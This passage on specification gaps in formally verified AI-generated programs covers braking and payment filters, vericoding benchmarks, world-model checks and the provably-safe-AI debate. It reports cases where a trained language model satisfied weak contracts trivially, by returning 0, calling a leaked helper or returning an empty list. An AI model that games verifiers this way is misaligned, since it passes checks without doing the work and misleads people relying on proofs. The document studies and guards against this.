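An incomplete specification allows some behaviour that its author would reject. This problem differs from an incomplete verifier, because the program may still be useless or dangerous even when the verifier works perfectly and the proof holds for every input.

### Why the search tends to use a gap

Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, a master's thesis at MIT, distinguishes the specification that the verifier receives, φ_given, from the one that the author had in mind, φ_intended. A proof establishes only that the program belongs to the set

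$$G = \{\,P : \forall x\;\; \varphi_{\text{given}}(x, P(x))\,\}$$

The gap consists of the programs in G that violate φ_intended. A synthesiser that works only from φ_given cannot rule them out, because every program in G is equally correct under φ_given. The program it returns depends on the order in which the learner tries candidates.

The order in which a learner tries programs often leads it to one that meets the specification but not the designer's intent. A learner that enumerates programs starts with the short ones, and programs that ignore their input are usually short. The specification allows the braking filter to let the car hold its speed only if d is at least v + v²/10. If the learner can propose any filter, the two shortest are "always allow" and "always brake". The verifier refutes the first and proves the second correct, so the loop ends with a filter that stops the car and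 never lets it move again.

The worked example reached "allow if d is at least 3v" instead, because its template contained no constant answers and its learner always took the smallest c. Neither precaution was part of the specification, so an engineer who replaces that learner with a language model loses both.

A language model favours the programs that it is most likely to write, and reinforcement learning can strengthen this preference. In Tan's experiments the model writes K programs for each task, and training compares each program's reward with the average for the group. If all K rewards are equal, the model learns nothing from that task. If each program passes with probability p, the chance that a group contains both passes and failures is

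$$1 - p^K - (1-p)^K$$

Tan's first experiment used groups of K = 8 attempts. Suppose a model writes the intended program for a hard task once in 1,000 attempts, but finds a trivial answer to a weakly specified task once in 20. The chance of a useful group is then 0.8% for the hard task and 34% for the weakly specified one. Early in training, the model would learn mostly from weakly specified tasks.

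A gap in the specification can also have no effect on the result. If the intended program is the shortest or most familiar member of G, the synthesiser will probably return it, and the gap may go unnoticed until someone changes the learner or the template.

### Six kinds of gap in one braking rule

The proof of the rule "allow if d is at least 3v" covers speeds up to 20 m/s and brakes that slow the car by 5 m/s every second. Small changes to the specification or the car produce six different failures.

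| Gap | In the braking example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Weak postcondition | The car only has to avoid passing the obstacle within the next second | "Allow if d is at least v" passes, and the car can reach the obstacle at 20 m/s |
| Over-strong precondition | Speeds above 20 m/s are outside the input space | At 25 m/s the rule allows 75 m, but the car needs 87.5 m |
| No demand for permissiveness | The specification only forbids unsafe actions | A filter that always brakes passes |
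| Missing variable or mode | The model has no variable for the obstacle's speed | If the obstacle approaches at 10 m/s, the rule allows 60 m at 20 m/s, but the car needs 110 m to stop before they meet |
| False environment assumption | The brakes deliver 4 m/s², not 5 | At 20 m/s the rule allows 60 m, but the car needs 70 m |
| Leaked answer | The specification defines a function safe(v, d) and requires the filter's output to equal it | The filter just calls safe(v, d), so it repeats any mistake in that function |

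An over-strong precondition does no harm if a speed limiter keeps the car below 20 m/s. Without a limiter, a car that is 75 m from the obstacle and holds 25 m/s for another second before braking hits it at about 11 m/s.

A false assumption is easier to correct than a missing variable. The figure of 5 m/s² appears in the formula, so an engineer can replace it with 4 and run the loop again, which would return c = 4. But the formula has no variable for the obstacle's speed, so no values of v and d can describe an approaching obstacle. The engineer has to rewrite the environment model before any tool can search for the failure.

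Engineers have met the permissiveness problem in practice. Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Safety in Artificial Intelligence and Reinforcement Learning Systems*, describe a project at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory that built a verified fallback controller, which takes over from the main controller when a collision is imminent. The team later recognised that the two controllers could interfere with each other and impede progress towards the goal. They present this as a design concern and report no measured failures. This concern led to a second project, which trained a neural network to avoid other aircraft while deviating as little as possible from its goal, and tried to verify the network directly.

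For the braking filter, the specification can simply require permissiveness by saying that the filter must allow the proposal whenever d is at least 60 m, which is enough distance at every speed up to 20 m/s. A filter that always brakes fails this requirement, and so does c = 4, which requires 80 m at 20 m/s. Since c = 1 and c = 2 are unsafe, c = 3 is the only whole number left, so the order in which the learner tries candidates no longer affects the result.

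A leaked answer may be harmless in a deployed filter. If safe(v, d) is correct, a filter that calls it is correct too, and the user has no reason to care how the synthesiser found that filter. The leak matters in training and benchmarks, where a pass should show that the model can write the program itself.

### Training a model on Dafny's verdicts

Tan trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open language model, to write Dafny programs from specifications with such gaps. Each task contained an English description, a formal contract and an empty function body. The 618 training tasks and 265 validation tasks were adapted from APPS, a collection of programming problems. A program earned 1 if Dafny verified it, 0.1 if it compiled but didn't verify, and 0 otherwise. It also earned 0 if it altered the contract or used a command that bypasses the proof.

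The average validation reward rose from 0.022 before training to a peak of 0.581. Because programs could earn partial credit, this peak means Dafny verified between 53% and 58% of them. By the end of training, the validation reward had fallen to 0.539 while the training reward had reached 0.752, which Tan interprets as overfitting.

Tan then inspected the outputs for five validation tasks that the software had logged. The verified programs were often very short, and they hardly changed late in training. In a task called Cowbell Packing, the only postcondition was that the result be at least 0, and the program returned 0. In a task about farmland, the contract defined a helper function,

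$$\text{RemainingFarmArea}(a, b) = ab - a - b + 1$$

and required the result to equal it. The program simply called the helper. Neither program altered its contract, so the check for cheating had nothing to find. Tan also saw the model settle on templates that compiled but didn't verify, which still earned 0.1.

Five tasks are less than 2% of the validation set. They show that the model used gaps, but not how much of the 0.581 came from them.

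Tan's attempt to clean the data gives indirect evidence of how common these gaps are. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each task in a wider pool of 2,334 Dafny tasks for difficulty, for how well the contract matched the English description, and for how much of the solution the contract gave away. Filtering on these scores kept 1,149 tasks, including 29% of those from APPS and 58% of the others, which suggests that APPS, the source for the first experiment, was unusually poor. The evidence is indirect because the filter also removed easy tasks and the scores came from a language model.

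A single-attempt run on the filtered tasks, again with a 7B model, peaked at 0.247 and finished at 0.097. The filtered tasks were harder and came from more sources, and Tan also changed the output format, so the drop from 0.581 doesn't measure the effect of the gaps alone.

The thesis's abstract reports that further training on the filtered tasks "improves the verified pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%". These numbers come from different models and measure different things. The 9.7% is the final average reward of the 7B model, which had one attempt per task and could earn partial credit. The 31.1% is the share of tasks that a 30B model solved within four attempts, with Dafny's error messages after each failure. Tan warns that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the feedback. A fairer comparison uses only the larger model, which solved 5.4% of the tasks within four attempts before training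 and 31.1% after it. Even this gain came mostly from better first attempts, as 87 of the 90 successful validation runs in the logs passed at the first attempt.

### A sorted list with nothing in it

Tan's tasks came from the benchmark presented in *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether language models can write verified programs from formal specifications. It contains 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean. Tan also co-wrote that paper, so the two works are not independent evidence.

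One Lean task asks for a function that sorts a list l and removes duplicates. Its specification for the result r is

$$\big(\forall x:\; x \in r \iff (x \in l \,\wedge\, \text{count}(r, x) = 1)\big) \;\wedge\; \text{sorted}(r)$$

where count(r, x) is the number of times x appears in r. A model wrote a function that returns the empty list for every input, and Lean accepted the proof. If r is empty, "x is in r" is false for every x. The right-hand side is false as well, because x appears 0 times rather than once. The two sides therefore always agree, and an empty list is trivially sorted.

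The formula in fact accepts any sorted selection of distinct elements from l. The task file includes the test input [5, 3, 5, 2, 3, 3, 9, 0, 123], which has six distinct values, so 2^6 = 64 different outputs satisfy the specification. Only [0, 2, 3, 5, 9, 123] is the intended one. Separating the two requirements closes the gap:

$$\big(\forall x:\; (x \in r \iff x \in l) \,\wedge\, \text{count}(r, x) \le 1\big) \;\wedge\; \text{sorted}(r)$$

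The original formula looks reasonable to a reader who knows what the function should do. The main experiments gave the model only the formal task, with no description in English. A single run on the test input would have exposed the empty list, but the test was not part of what the model had to prove.

Other gaps in the benchmark are easier to see. One specification for convolution, a standard way of combining two lists of numbers, requires only that the output have the right length, so a list of zeros of that length passes. The Dafny version of another task left several helper functions undefined. A language model translating the task into Verus filled them in with placeholders, including one that always returns the word "dummy".

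Bursuc and colleagues inspected five randomly chosen successful programs for each language and data source. About 9% of the programs' specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations. The sample was small, at most about 125 programs, and it gave small data sources as much weight as large ones.

It also contained only successes, which can inflate the share of weak specifications. Suppose 5% of specifications are weak, and a model satisfies all of those but only half of the rest. Weak specifications then make up 9.5% of its successes. For the same reason, a collection of verified programs will have a larger share of weak specifications than the set of specifications it started from.

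A weak specification can still be hard to satisfy, since even a trivial program needs a proof that Lean accepts. Bursuc and colleagues report results separately for 4,006 Lean tasks whose specifications they consider weaker. GPT-5 solved a larger share of these than of the other Lean tasks (38.0% against 17.9%), but Claude Opus 4.1 solved a smaller share (6.1% against 10.7%). The two sets of tasks also differ in other ways.

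### A missing wall that passes the tests

Like contracts, environment models can have gaps, and engineers often accept a model because it matches recorded data. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, measured how often this kind of check fails to detect a missing rule in code world models, which are programs that predict how an environment responds to actions. A language model writes the program, and a planner uses it to choose actions.

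In the main example, a cart moves along a line with a small reward to the left and a large one far to the right, but a wall blocks the cart from reaching the large one. The planner's model omits the wall but is otherwise exact, so the planner drives right, hits the wall and keeps pushing against it for the rest of the run. With the wall at position 8, the planner scores 0.02 on average, compared with 17.77 for the same planner with a correct model and 0.53 for random actions.

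The check runs the cart N times with random actions and accepts the model if it predicts every step correctly. If each run touches the wall with probability r, the chance that none of them does is (1 − r)^N. Aguilar Martín defines the danger as

$$\text{danger} = \frac{J_{\text{true}} - J_{\text{model}}}{J_{\text{true}} - J_{\text{random}}} \times (1-r)^N$$

J is the average score with the correct model, the faulty model or random actions. The fraction measures how much the score drops when the planner uses the faulty model. It equals 1 if the planner scores no better than random actions. It was close to 1 for every position of the wall.

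| Position of the wall | Runs that touch it | Danger, N = 20 | Danger, N = 40 | Danger, N = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13.5% | 0.056 | 0.003 | 0.00001 |
| 8 | 1.14% | 0.818 | 0.650 | 0.410 |
| 10 | 0.24% | 0.930 | 0.886 | 0.804 |

Aguilar Martín repeated the 40-run check 300 times with the wall at position 8. The faulty model passed 66.7% of these checks, close to the 66.2% that the formula predicts from a separate estimate of r. Bringing the chance of a miss below 1% would take about 400 runs with the wall at position 8, and about 1,900 with it at position 10.

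Random actions are a poor test here because the planner behaves so differently. With the wall at position 8, only 1.14% of random runs touched it, but the planner with the faulty model hit it in every run. Tightening the check's tolerance for prediction errors from 0.3 to a billionth did not change how often it caught the missing wall, because the model's predictions are exact until the cart reaches the wall.

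The harm also depends on the planner. Another planning method, which seldom searched beyond the wall, lost almost nothing with the faulty model. A stronger planner may search further, so this result is no reason to trust the model.

Aguilar Martín then had GPT-5.4 and a smaller version of it write the world model themselves, from a description and 40 random runs. When the description mentioned the wall, all 40 programs were correct. When it didn't, the result depended on whether the runs included a collision. In 20 separate sets of runs that never touched the wall, every resulting program passed the check but left out the wall, and the planner went straight into it. With a collision in the data, both language models inferred the exact rule every time.

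In two dimensions, however, none of 156 attempts recovered the missing rule, which was a region of the plane that stops anything entering it, even though the data included contacts with the region. The programs most often used a threshold on one coordinate instead.

*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026), an earlier companion paper, found the same pattern in discrete games. In nine of the ten cases where a rule was missing from the sampled games, the synthesised program passed the check. In the tenth, the program failed because it got other rules wrong.

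These are small simulated systems with no sensor noise, and the choice of planner matters, so the danger may be larger or smaller elsewhere. But the formula for the chance of a miss holds for any rare event if the test runs are independent. It also applies to the environment model behind a safety filter, and the filter's proof would not protect against the missing wall.

### Why more counterexamples do not help

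Running the counterexample loop for longer cannot close a gap in the specification that let a useless filter through. Each counterexample requires later candidates to meet φ_given on one more input, and every program in G already meets it on every input. The loop therefore never removes a member of G, including the filter that always brakes.

An engineer would object at once to a filter that brakes at 10 m/s with 1,000 m of clear road. But a counterexample is an unsafe proposal that the filter allows, so a filter that never allows anything has no counterexamples. A more powerful solver, a second verifier or a longer time limit wouldn't change the result, because each only makes it more certain that the program is in G. A better learner may reach the unwanted program sooner.

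Closing the gap requires changing what the verifier checks. If an engineer raises the speed limit in the precondition from 20 to 25 m/s, the verifier can return v = 25, d = 75, and the loop moves on to c = 4. The loop could not have made this change itself because 25 m/s was outside its input space.

The missing wall is different because the counterexamples come from the environment. A recorded collision contradicts the program even though the written description never mentioned a wall, so more data can help. Until the data include a collision, though, the same limit applies. Aguilar Martín proves that if two models differ only where the data never reach, they get the same score on any measure based on their predictions for those data. A preference for the right model must then come from the specification or the learner's prior assumptions. Those assumptions can also be wrong. In a similar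 experiment with a pendulum that has a stop on one side, four programs by the GPT models included a nonexistent second stop on the other side, which their data could not refute.

Unlike the verifier's counterexamples, an example of the intended behaviour can rule out the filter that always brakes. That filter fails if an engineer requires it to allow v = 20, d = 60. But a single example constrains the program only on that input. A filter that allows only this pair and brakes otherwise would still pass, whereas the general requirement to allow the proposal whenever d is at least 60 rules it out. Such examples and requirements have to come from outside the formula, for instance from a person, an older program or a record of how the system behaves.

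## Finding the gaps in a specification

The counterexample loop can't find a gap between the specification and what its author wants, so an engineer has to check the specification itself. The table lists seven checks in a sensible order, from quick automatic ones to those that need a person's time.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Some input satisfies the precondition | Contradictory conditions, under which every program passes | Preconditions that exclude only some valid inputs |
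| 2. Trivial programs fail | Postconditions that a constant answer satisfies | Gaps that only a less obvious program uses |
| 3. The postcondition refers to the stated requirement | Missing postconditions, and requirements that nobody connected to the program | Requirements that are too weak |
| 4. The contract rejects known wrong outputs | Weak postconditions, with a concrete case for each | Errors that no stored case touches |
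| 5. Altered programs fail verification | Behaviour that the contract leaves open | Errors that the program and contract share |
| 6. Two independently written contracts agree | Different readings of the request, with an input that separates them | Mistakes that both authors made |
| 7. An expert accepts concrete examples | Precise contracts that nobody wants | Cases that the expert never sees |

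### Three checks on a payment filter

Suppose an agent can make payments. A filter receives the requested amount a and the remaining budget b, both in whole pence, and returns the amount p to send. The user has asked that the agent never pay more than the remaining budget. A first contract might have the precondition b ≥ 0 and the postcondition p ≤ b.

Some input clearly satisfies the precondition, so the first useful check is whether a trivial program meets the contract. A filter that always returns 0 meets it for every a and b. A synthesiser could therefore return that filter, and the agent would never pay anyone.

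The second check uses a known wrong output. If the agent asks to pay 30p from a budget of 100p, sending 70p is wrong, but the contract accepts it because 70 is less than 100. An engineer can close both gaps with a stricter postcondition:

$$p = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } a \le b \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For the third check, a colleague who has seen only the user's request writes a second contract, p = min(a, b). A solver then looks for values that one contract accepts and the other rejects. It might return a = 120, b = 100, p = 0. The first contract blocks this payment, while the second sends 100p. Both comply with the request, so the user has to decide whether to allow partial payments.

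The two contracts agree when a = −50 and b = 100, because both send −50p. If the payment system ignores negative amounts but the budget code subtracts them, the remaining budget grows to 150p and the agent can overspend. Neither author thought of negative amounts, so comparing their contracts doesn't reveal the problem.

### Contracts that require nothing

If no input satisfies the precondition, the verifier accepts any program because it has nothing to check. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 7,081 contracts for this defect and for postconditions that are true of every output. Language models had written the contracts for Rust functions, and Verus had accepted them. Only 104 had either defect.

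The results for Java were much worse. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) studied 14,936 specifications that had passed a verifier and found that 22.7% had no postcondition. Houdini, an older tool that fills in templates and deletes whatever the verifier refutes, had the highest acceptance rate, reaching 94% on one benchmark. But the verifier never refutes a precondition, so contradictory preconditions accumulate. In 90.7% of Houdini's verified specifications that had a postcondition, the precondition rejected every valid input.

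An engineer should therefore check that the precondition allows several ordinary inputs, not just that some input satisfies it. In one of Misu and colleagues' examples, a language model wrote a precondition for a function that swaps upper and lower case. The precondition allows the characters from "A" to "z" in the standard ordering but excludes "+", which the function correctly leaves unchanged.

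Checking whether trivial programs satisfy a specification catches more gaps than testing whether its postcondition is always true. For example, the postcondition p ≤ b is false for many outputs, but a program that always returns 0 satisfies it. Useful trivial programs include those that return a constant, an empty list or the unchanged input. For a filter that only allows or blocks, they are "always allow" and "always block".

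The third check tests whether the proof is linked to the stated requirement. In Dafny, an engineer can define the requirement as a named formula in one file and write the program in another. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that checks whether at least one postcondition refers to a definition in the requirements file. This check takes less than 10 milliseconds per component.

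In one published method, a language model writes Dafny code that a compiler then turns into Python. With Claude Opus 4.7 as the model, Dafny accepted 99.1% of 1,640 samples on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Only 1.9% of the accepted samples had a postcondition tied to a separately defined requirement, and 94.7% had no postcondition. The published prompt may explain this, because its example has no postcondition. The example puts the expected results in test statements, which Dafny assumes to be true during verification and checks only when the program runs.

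Most of the programs were nevertheless right, judging by HumanEval's basic tests, which 92.6% of the samples passed. For a program without a postcondition, Dafny had proved properties such as termination, but not that the answer was correct.

Vempaty and colleagues warn that a missing tie to a named requirement does not prove that a contract is vacuous. A postcondition written out in full beside the program fails the check even if it is correct. A postcondition can also be tied to a useless requirement. In one of their examples, the program should return the largest number in a list, but the named requirement is only that the result be at least 0, so a program that returns 0 for the list [5, 3, 7] passes.

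Their own pipeline, VCG, enforces the tie for every component it verifies, but 11.5% of its fully verified programs on one Rust benchmark (124 of 1,080) and 14.8% on another (229 of 1,545) failed hidden tests. Some of these failures may come from the translation into Rust or from errors in the tests, so the figures are not exact rates of faulty specifications.

### Testing the contract on known cases

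A precondition can exclude valid inputs or admit invalid ones, and a postcondition can reject correct outputs or accept wrong ones. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tests for all four errors and illustrates them with a program that finds the leftmost position of a number k in a sorted list, counting from 0, or returns −1 if k isn't there.

| Error | Faulty contract | Test that exposes it |
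|---|---|---|
| Excludes a valid input | Each number must be larger than the one before | [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] |
| Admits an invalid input | Only the length of the list matters | [3, 2, 3], which isn't sorted |
| Rejects a right output | The result must be a position in the list | k = 24 in the first list, result −1 |
| Accepts a wrong output | Any position of k will do | k = 20 in the first list, result 3 instead of 1 |

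The 581 tasks come from Codeforces, a programming contest site where competitors submit "hacks", inputs designed to break other people's solutions. Outputs from broken solutions are useful tests because they result from mistakes real programmers made. The language model sees three sample tests and writes a precondition and postcondition in Verus. It succeeds only if these conditions also classify every hidden test correctly.

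Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of six models, succeeded on 77.8% of the tasks, and GPT-5.3-Codex on 57.8%. GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 76.6% if Agarwal and colleagues had counted only the cases that a contract must accept. Tests made only of correct examples therefore miss many weak contracts. A model can also solve a problem in code and still write a wrong contract for it. Of the 187 problems for which GPT-5.3-Codex's contract was wrong and Agarwal and colleagues had its code, the model had solved 153 in Python.

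The papers use conflicting terms for these errors. In Verus-SpecGym and VerusEval, a "complete" specification accepts all correct behaviour, whereas in Spec-Harness a "complete" postcondition rejects wrong outputs.

Spec-Harness gives each of the four errors its own score, so an engineer can see which clause to change and in which direction. It replaces the program's body with one fixed input and output, then uses the verifier to try to prove either that the contract accepts the pair or that it rejects it. If the verifier can prove neither, the pair doesn't count. Of the verified Java specifications, only 35.6% scored at least 0.75 both for accepting correct outputs and for rejecting incorrect ones. Two human raters judged 100 of the specifications, and the 0.75 rule matched their verdict on 67, so the score is only a rough guide to quality.

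To measure how much such tests miss, Wang and colleagues made 943 contracts slightly too strong or too weak. Their tests detected 81.8% of the changes. In one case, a precondition required N to be above 0 and a list to have length N. When they deleted the first condition, no test detected the change, because every invalid input in the suite also broke the second. An engineer should therefore test each condition in a precondition with an invalid input that breaks only that condition, and each condition in a postcondition with a wrong output that breaks only that condition.

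### Verifying altered programs

The fifth check makes small changes to a correct program and verifies each altered version against the same contract. In the payment filter, replacing a ≤ b with a < b blocks a payment that uses up the budget exactly. The altered filter still satisfies the first contract, p ≤ b, so that contract doesn't specify what should happen at the limit. The altered filter fails the stricter contract.

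FormalBench, an earlier benchmark for Java specifications, uses this check to measure completeness as the share of altered programs that fail verification. Misu and colleagues report this measure for 33 altered versions of the function that swaps upper and lower case. An empty specification scored 0.09, one written by a language model scored 0.36, and an exact one scored 0.94.

The empty specification should have scored 0. It scored higher because the verifier couldn't prove a range check in some altered code, and FormalBench counts any failed verification as a detection. The exact specification could not reach 1 because two altered versions behave the same as the original. The score is also little help in deciding what to fix. The language model's specification had a precondition that was too strict and a weak postcondition, and removing the precondition raised the score only from 0.36 to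 0.39.

On 55 other specifications, however, the measure matched human ratings of completeness more closely than Spec-Harness's own score did. It can therefore rank specifications, although only 27% of its detections came from a postcondition that rejected the altered program. Engineers using this check should discard timeouts and unrelated proof failures, then inspect the altered programs that still verify.

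### Comparing two contracts

Writing an independent second contract can take a lot of work. *Re:Form* (Yan, Che et al., 2025) cites an estimate that two computer scientists may need about 220 hours to specify 50 entry-level programs. The paper proposes translating the user's request and the program's code into specifications separately, then proving that the two are equivalent. If the program doesn't do what the user asked, the proof should fail.

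Wang and colleagues compare a generated contract, with precondition P and postcondition Q, to a reference contract with P₀ and Q₀. They use Verus to try to prove four implications, and each failed proof suggests a different problem.

| Implication that fails | What this suggests about the generated contract |
|---|---|
| P₀ ⇒ P | It excludes inputs that the reference admits |
| Q ⇒ Q₀ | It accepts outputs that the reference rejects |
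| P ⇒ P₀ | It admits inputs that the reference excludes |
| Q₀ ⇒ Q | It guarantees more than the reference does |

A failed proof doesn't establish that the contracts differ, because Verus is an incomplete verifier. Any difference may also be limited to inputs that neither precondition allows. A concrete input and output on which the contracts disagree would prove that they differ, so it is worth running a solver or a test generator to look for one.

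This comparison is stricter than testing. Verus could prove equivalence to the reference for only 63.2% of the accepted contracts that passed every available test. Wang and colleagues found that 42.3% of all accepted contracts passed the tests, the comparison and the checks for vacuity.

Sometimes the reference is the faulty contract. For a function that returns the smallest number in an array, the reference did not require the result to be in the array, but 11 accepted contracts from five models did. After Wang and colleagues added the requirement to the reference, Verus proved 10 of the 11 equivalent to it. They used patterns like this to choose 61 of their 762 references for review, and the reviewers identified 36 as probably defective. Because they chose references that looked suspicious, the defective share of all 762 is probably much lower.

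### Showing examples to an expert

A domain expert may not be able to read a formula but can usually judge a case such as "the agent asks for 120p, the budget is 100p, and the filter sends 100p". A solver can generate such cases from the contract. The most informative ones use inputs at the limits of the allowed range, distinguish between two candidate contracts, or show an output that the contract allows but the program never produces. For the payment filter, a request for −50p would be one of the first cases to show the expert.

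Some evidence suggests that people judge single cases more consistently than whole contracts. Misu and colleagues' two raters also judged 64 single checks without seeing Spec-Harness's verdicts. Their agreement was 0.94 on the single checks and 0.75 on the overall adequacy of a specification, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Both raters were doctoral students in computer science, so this is weak evidence about experts in banking or medicine.

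A language model is a poor substitute for the expert. When Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-5.3-Codex to judge its own specifications, it approved 49 of the 191 that the researchers' tests had shown to be wrong.

The expert can also miss whatever the examples leave out. The payment contract has no variable for currency, so requests for 30 dollars and 30 pence may both appear as a = 30. An example should therefore show the complete action as well as the values that reach the contract.

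### Why no check is conclusive without a reference

Suppose one user wants the payment filter to block any request above the budget, and another wants it to send whatever is left in the budget. The contract p = min(a, b) is right only for the second user. A check that uses only the contract must return the same answer for both, so it can't establish whether the contract is complete for either of them.

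Some checks work without a reference, but they can only find faults. For example, proving that no input satisfies the precondition shows that the contract is useless, but proving that some input satisfies it shows almost nothing about whether the contract is correct.

To establish more, the check needs information about what the user wants. No finite list of test cases is enough when the number of possible inputs is unlimited, because two contracts can agree on every listed case and differ on another input. A full reference contract covers every input, and a solver may prove that the new contract is equivalent to it. But that proof only shows that the new contract is as good as the reference, which may be wrong.

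### Rewarding stronger specifications

Training a model only on a verifier's verdicts does little to encourage strong specifications, since weak ones are easier to prove. Re:Form and SpecRL change the reward. Both give the model a Dafny program without its specification, and the model has to write a specification that the program satisfies.

Re:Form trains small language models by reinforcement learning and measures whether their specifications are at least as strong as a reference. In *SpecRL*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a version that rewards the model when Dafny can prove that its specification implies the reference. This reward is all or nothing, so the model gets no extra reward for a specification stronger than the reference.

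SpecRL instead rewards the share of known wrong outputs that the specification rejects. Huang and colleagues run the original program on chosen inputs, and a language model changes the outputs to plausible wrong values. The total reward has four parts:

- 0.05 for output that contains Dafny code
- 0.15 if the code compiles
- 0.30 if Dafny verifies it
- up to 0.50 for rejecting wrong outputs, which counts only after verification succeeds

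A vacuous specification earns 0 in total. Otherwise it could score higher than a serious attempt that fails verification.

One of their examples is a function that reports whether a list contains an item with a given name. The reference specification requires only that a matching item exists whenever the function reports "found". It rejects only 2 of 8 wrong outputs, because a program that never reports "found" satisfies it. The Re:Form-style model added that the function must report "found" if the first item matches. The resulting specification is stronger than the reference and earned the full reward, though it rejects only 5 of the 8. The SpecRL model's specification requires the function to report "found" exactly when at least one item matches, and it rejects all 8.

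Huang and colleagues then tested models with seven billion parameters on 232 longer programs. With one attempt per program, the specifications rejected 18.2% of wrong outputs before reinforcement learning, 17.6% with the Re:Form-style reward and 24.3% with SpecRL. SpecRL also raised the share of programs that verified from about 5% to 10.4%, perhaps partly because a weak specification for one function can block proofs about the code that calls it.

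The verification requirement was essential. When Huang and colleagues removed it in a smaller model, the specifications rejected more wrong outputs (29.4% instead of 22.2%), but fewer specifications passed verification than before reinforcement learning.

SpecRL uses the program itself as its reference. If the payment filter sends −50p when asked to, SpecRL treats −50p as the right output, and a specification that forbids it fails verification. The method is suitable for documenting a program that people already trust. For a new safety filter, the test cases have to come from the user's requirements.

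Engineers can also use the checks without training a model. Misu and colleagues showed coding agents Spec-Harness's scores while the agents worked, and measured the results on tests the agents never saw. On one benchmark of 120 tasks, the share of Codex's specifications that verified and met the 0.75 rule rose from 60% to 75%. Two other agents also improved, by 3 to 10 percentage points. But on a second benchmark, the share of Claude Code's specifications that verified fell from 68% to 45%, because stronger postconditions are harder to prove.

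### Revising the specification after deployment

Some gaps appear only when the system is in use. An outer loop around the counterexample loop can then repair the specification:

1. Deploy the filter with a monitor that checks the assumptions in its environment model.
2. When an assumption fails, record what happened.
3. Revise the specification so that it covers the recorded behaviour.
4. Synthesise and verify a new filter, and repeat the checks on the revised contract.

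*Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an automatic method for repairing a shield's specification. The specification is written in GR(1), a restricted form of temporal logic, and requires the system to meet certain guarantees if the environment satisfies certain assumptions. After a violation, a program that learns logical rules from examples proposes a revised specification, and a synthesiser checks whether any shield can satisfy it. If one can, the new shield replaces the old one.

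*Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) requires the revised assumptions to admit the recorded behaviour and everything the old assumptions admitted. Some system must also be able to satisfy the revised specification. Replacing every assumption and guarantee with "true" would meet these conditions, so the revision must also keep as much of the original specification as possible.

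Suppose the tank filter's monitor finds that the level rose by 0.3 litres more than the filter added, because of rain. The revised assumption might allow up to 0.5 litres of rain per step, which no filter can handle without a drain, so synthesis fails. A repair program could make synthesis succeed by deleting the guarantee that the tank never overflows, which is the only reason to have the filter. The engineer should therefore mark the guarantees that repair may not weaken. *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (2024) similarly lets repair change assumptions about the results of a robot's skills, but not a set of "hard" assumptions.

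A monitor that checks assumptions can't detect every unexpected behaviour. When the payment filter sends −50p, no assumption fails and the contract holds, so someone has to notice the wrong budget and report it. The fix is to add a clause to the postcondition that requires p = 0 whenever a is negative. Adding a ≥ 0 to the precondition would also make the proof succeed, but it would rely on the agent never to request a negative amount, and the filter exists because the agent can't be relied on.

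One incident also fits many clauses. The 0.3 litres of rain would justify a limit of 0.3, 0.5 or 5 litres per step, and a limit that is too low will lead to another failure. The engineer needs other evidence, such as weather records, to choose the limit. Storing each incident as a permanent test case at least ensures that a later revision doesn't reopen the same gap.

The outer loop reveals a gap only after something has gone wrong. That may be acceptable for a payment of a few pence, but most gaps in a filter that prevents collisions have to be found in simulation or in low-speed trials.

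## Which harms can be specified, and the dispute over proof-based AI safety

An expert can say which payments a filter should refuse, and an engineer can turn that judgement into a formula. But many of the harms people fear from AI, such as deception, have no agreed formula. This is central to a dispute about how much of AI safety can rest on proof.

### The case for proof

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that even a superintelligent system can't do what is provably impossible. They want computer chips, drones and DNA synthesis machines to refuse any program or action that comes without a proof that it meets a specification. An untrusted AI may write the proof, because a simple program can check it. (The Lean bugs described earlier show that the checker itself must be right.)

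*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, 2024) describes a more general design with a world model (the paper's term for the environment model), a safety specification and a verifier. The design allows weaker guarantees than a proof over all inputs, such as an upper limit on the probability of breaking the specification.

One argument for this design is that people can review a specification more easily than the system it governs. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are simpler than a program that plays chess well. Regulators and the public could inspect and challenge a specification without understanding the AI.

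The other argument is that AI makes proofs easier to produce. Tegmark and Omohundro report that AI systems proved 56.5% of the theorems in the MetaMath library in 2020 and 82.6% in 2022. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes extracting an addition algorithm from a neural network, converting it to Python and proving in Dafny that it adds all numbers correctly. He calls this a toy example, and addition is unusually easy to specify. But language models now also write proofs for control systems and agents, as in LLM2Cert and Soteria, so the prediction that proofs would become easier has held up well.

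### The case against

Dickson (2024) objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that a proof is about symbols, not the physical world. Engineers formally verified software for the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021, but the proof did not cover the landing. Dickson reports that about half of all Mars missions have failed, and that one analysis attributes about 20% of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

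Another objection is that nobody can write the specification. Rohin Shah raised it in the Alignment Newsletter in 2019, responding to an interview with Pushmeet Kohli of DeepMind. Shah guessed that engineers could specify the safety of traffic lights, but saw no way to specify what people want from advanced AI. Kohli also considered specification a major challenge, but saw it as a familiar software problem and hoped that systems could learn specifications. Neither offered a proof, and Shah said he wasn't sure why they disagreed.

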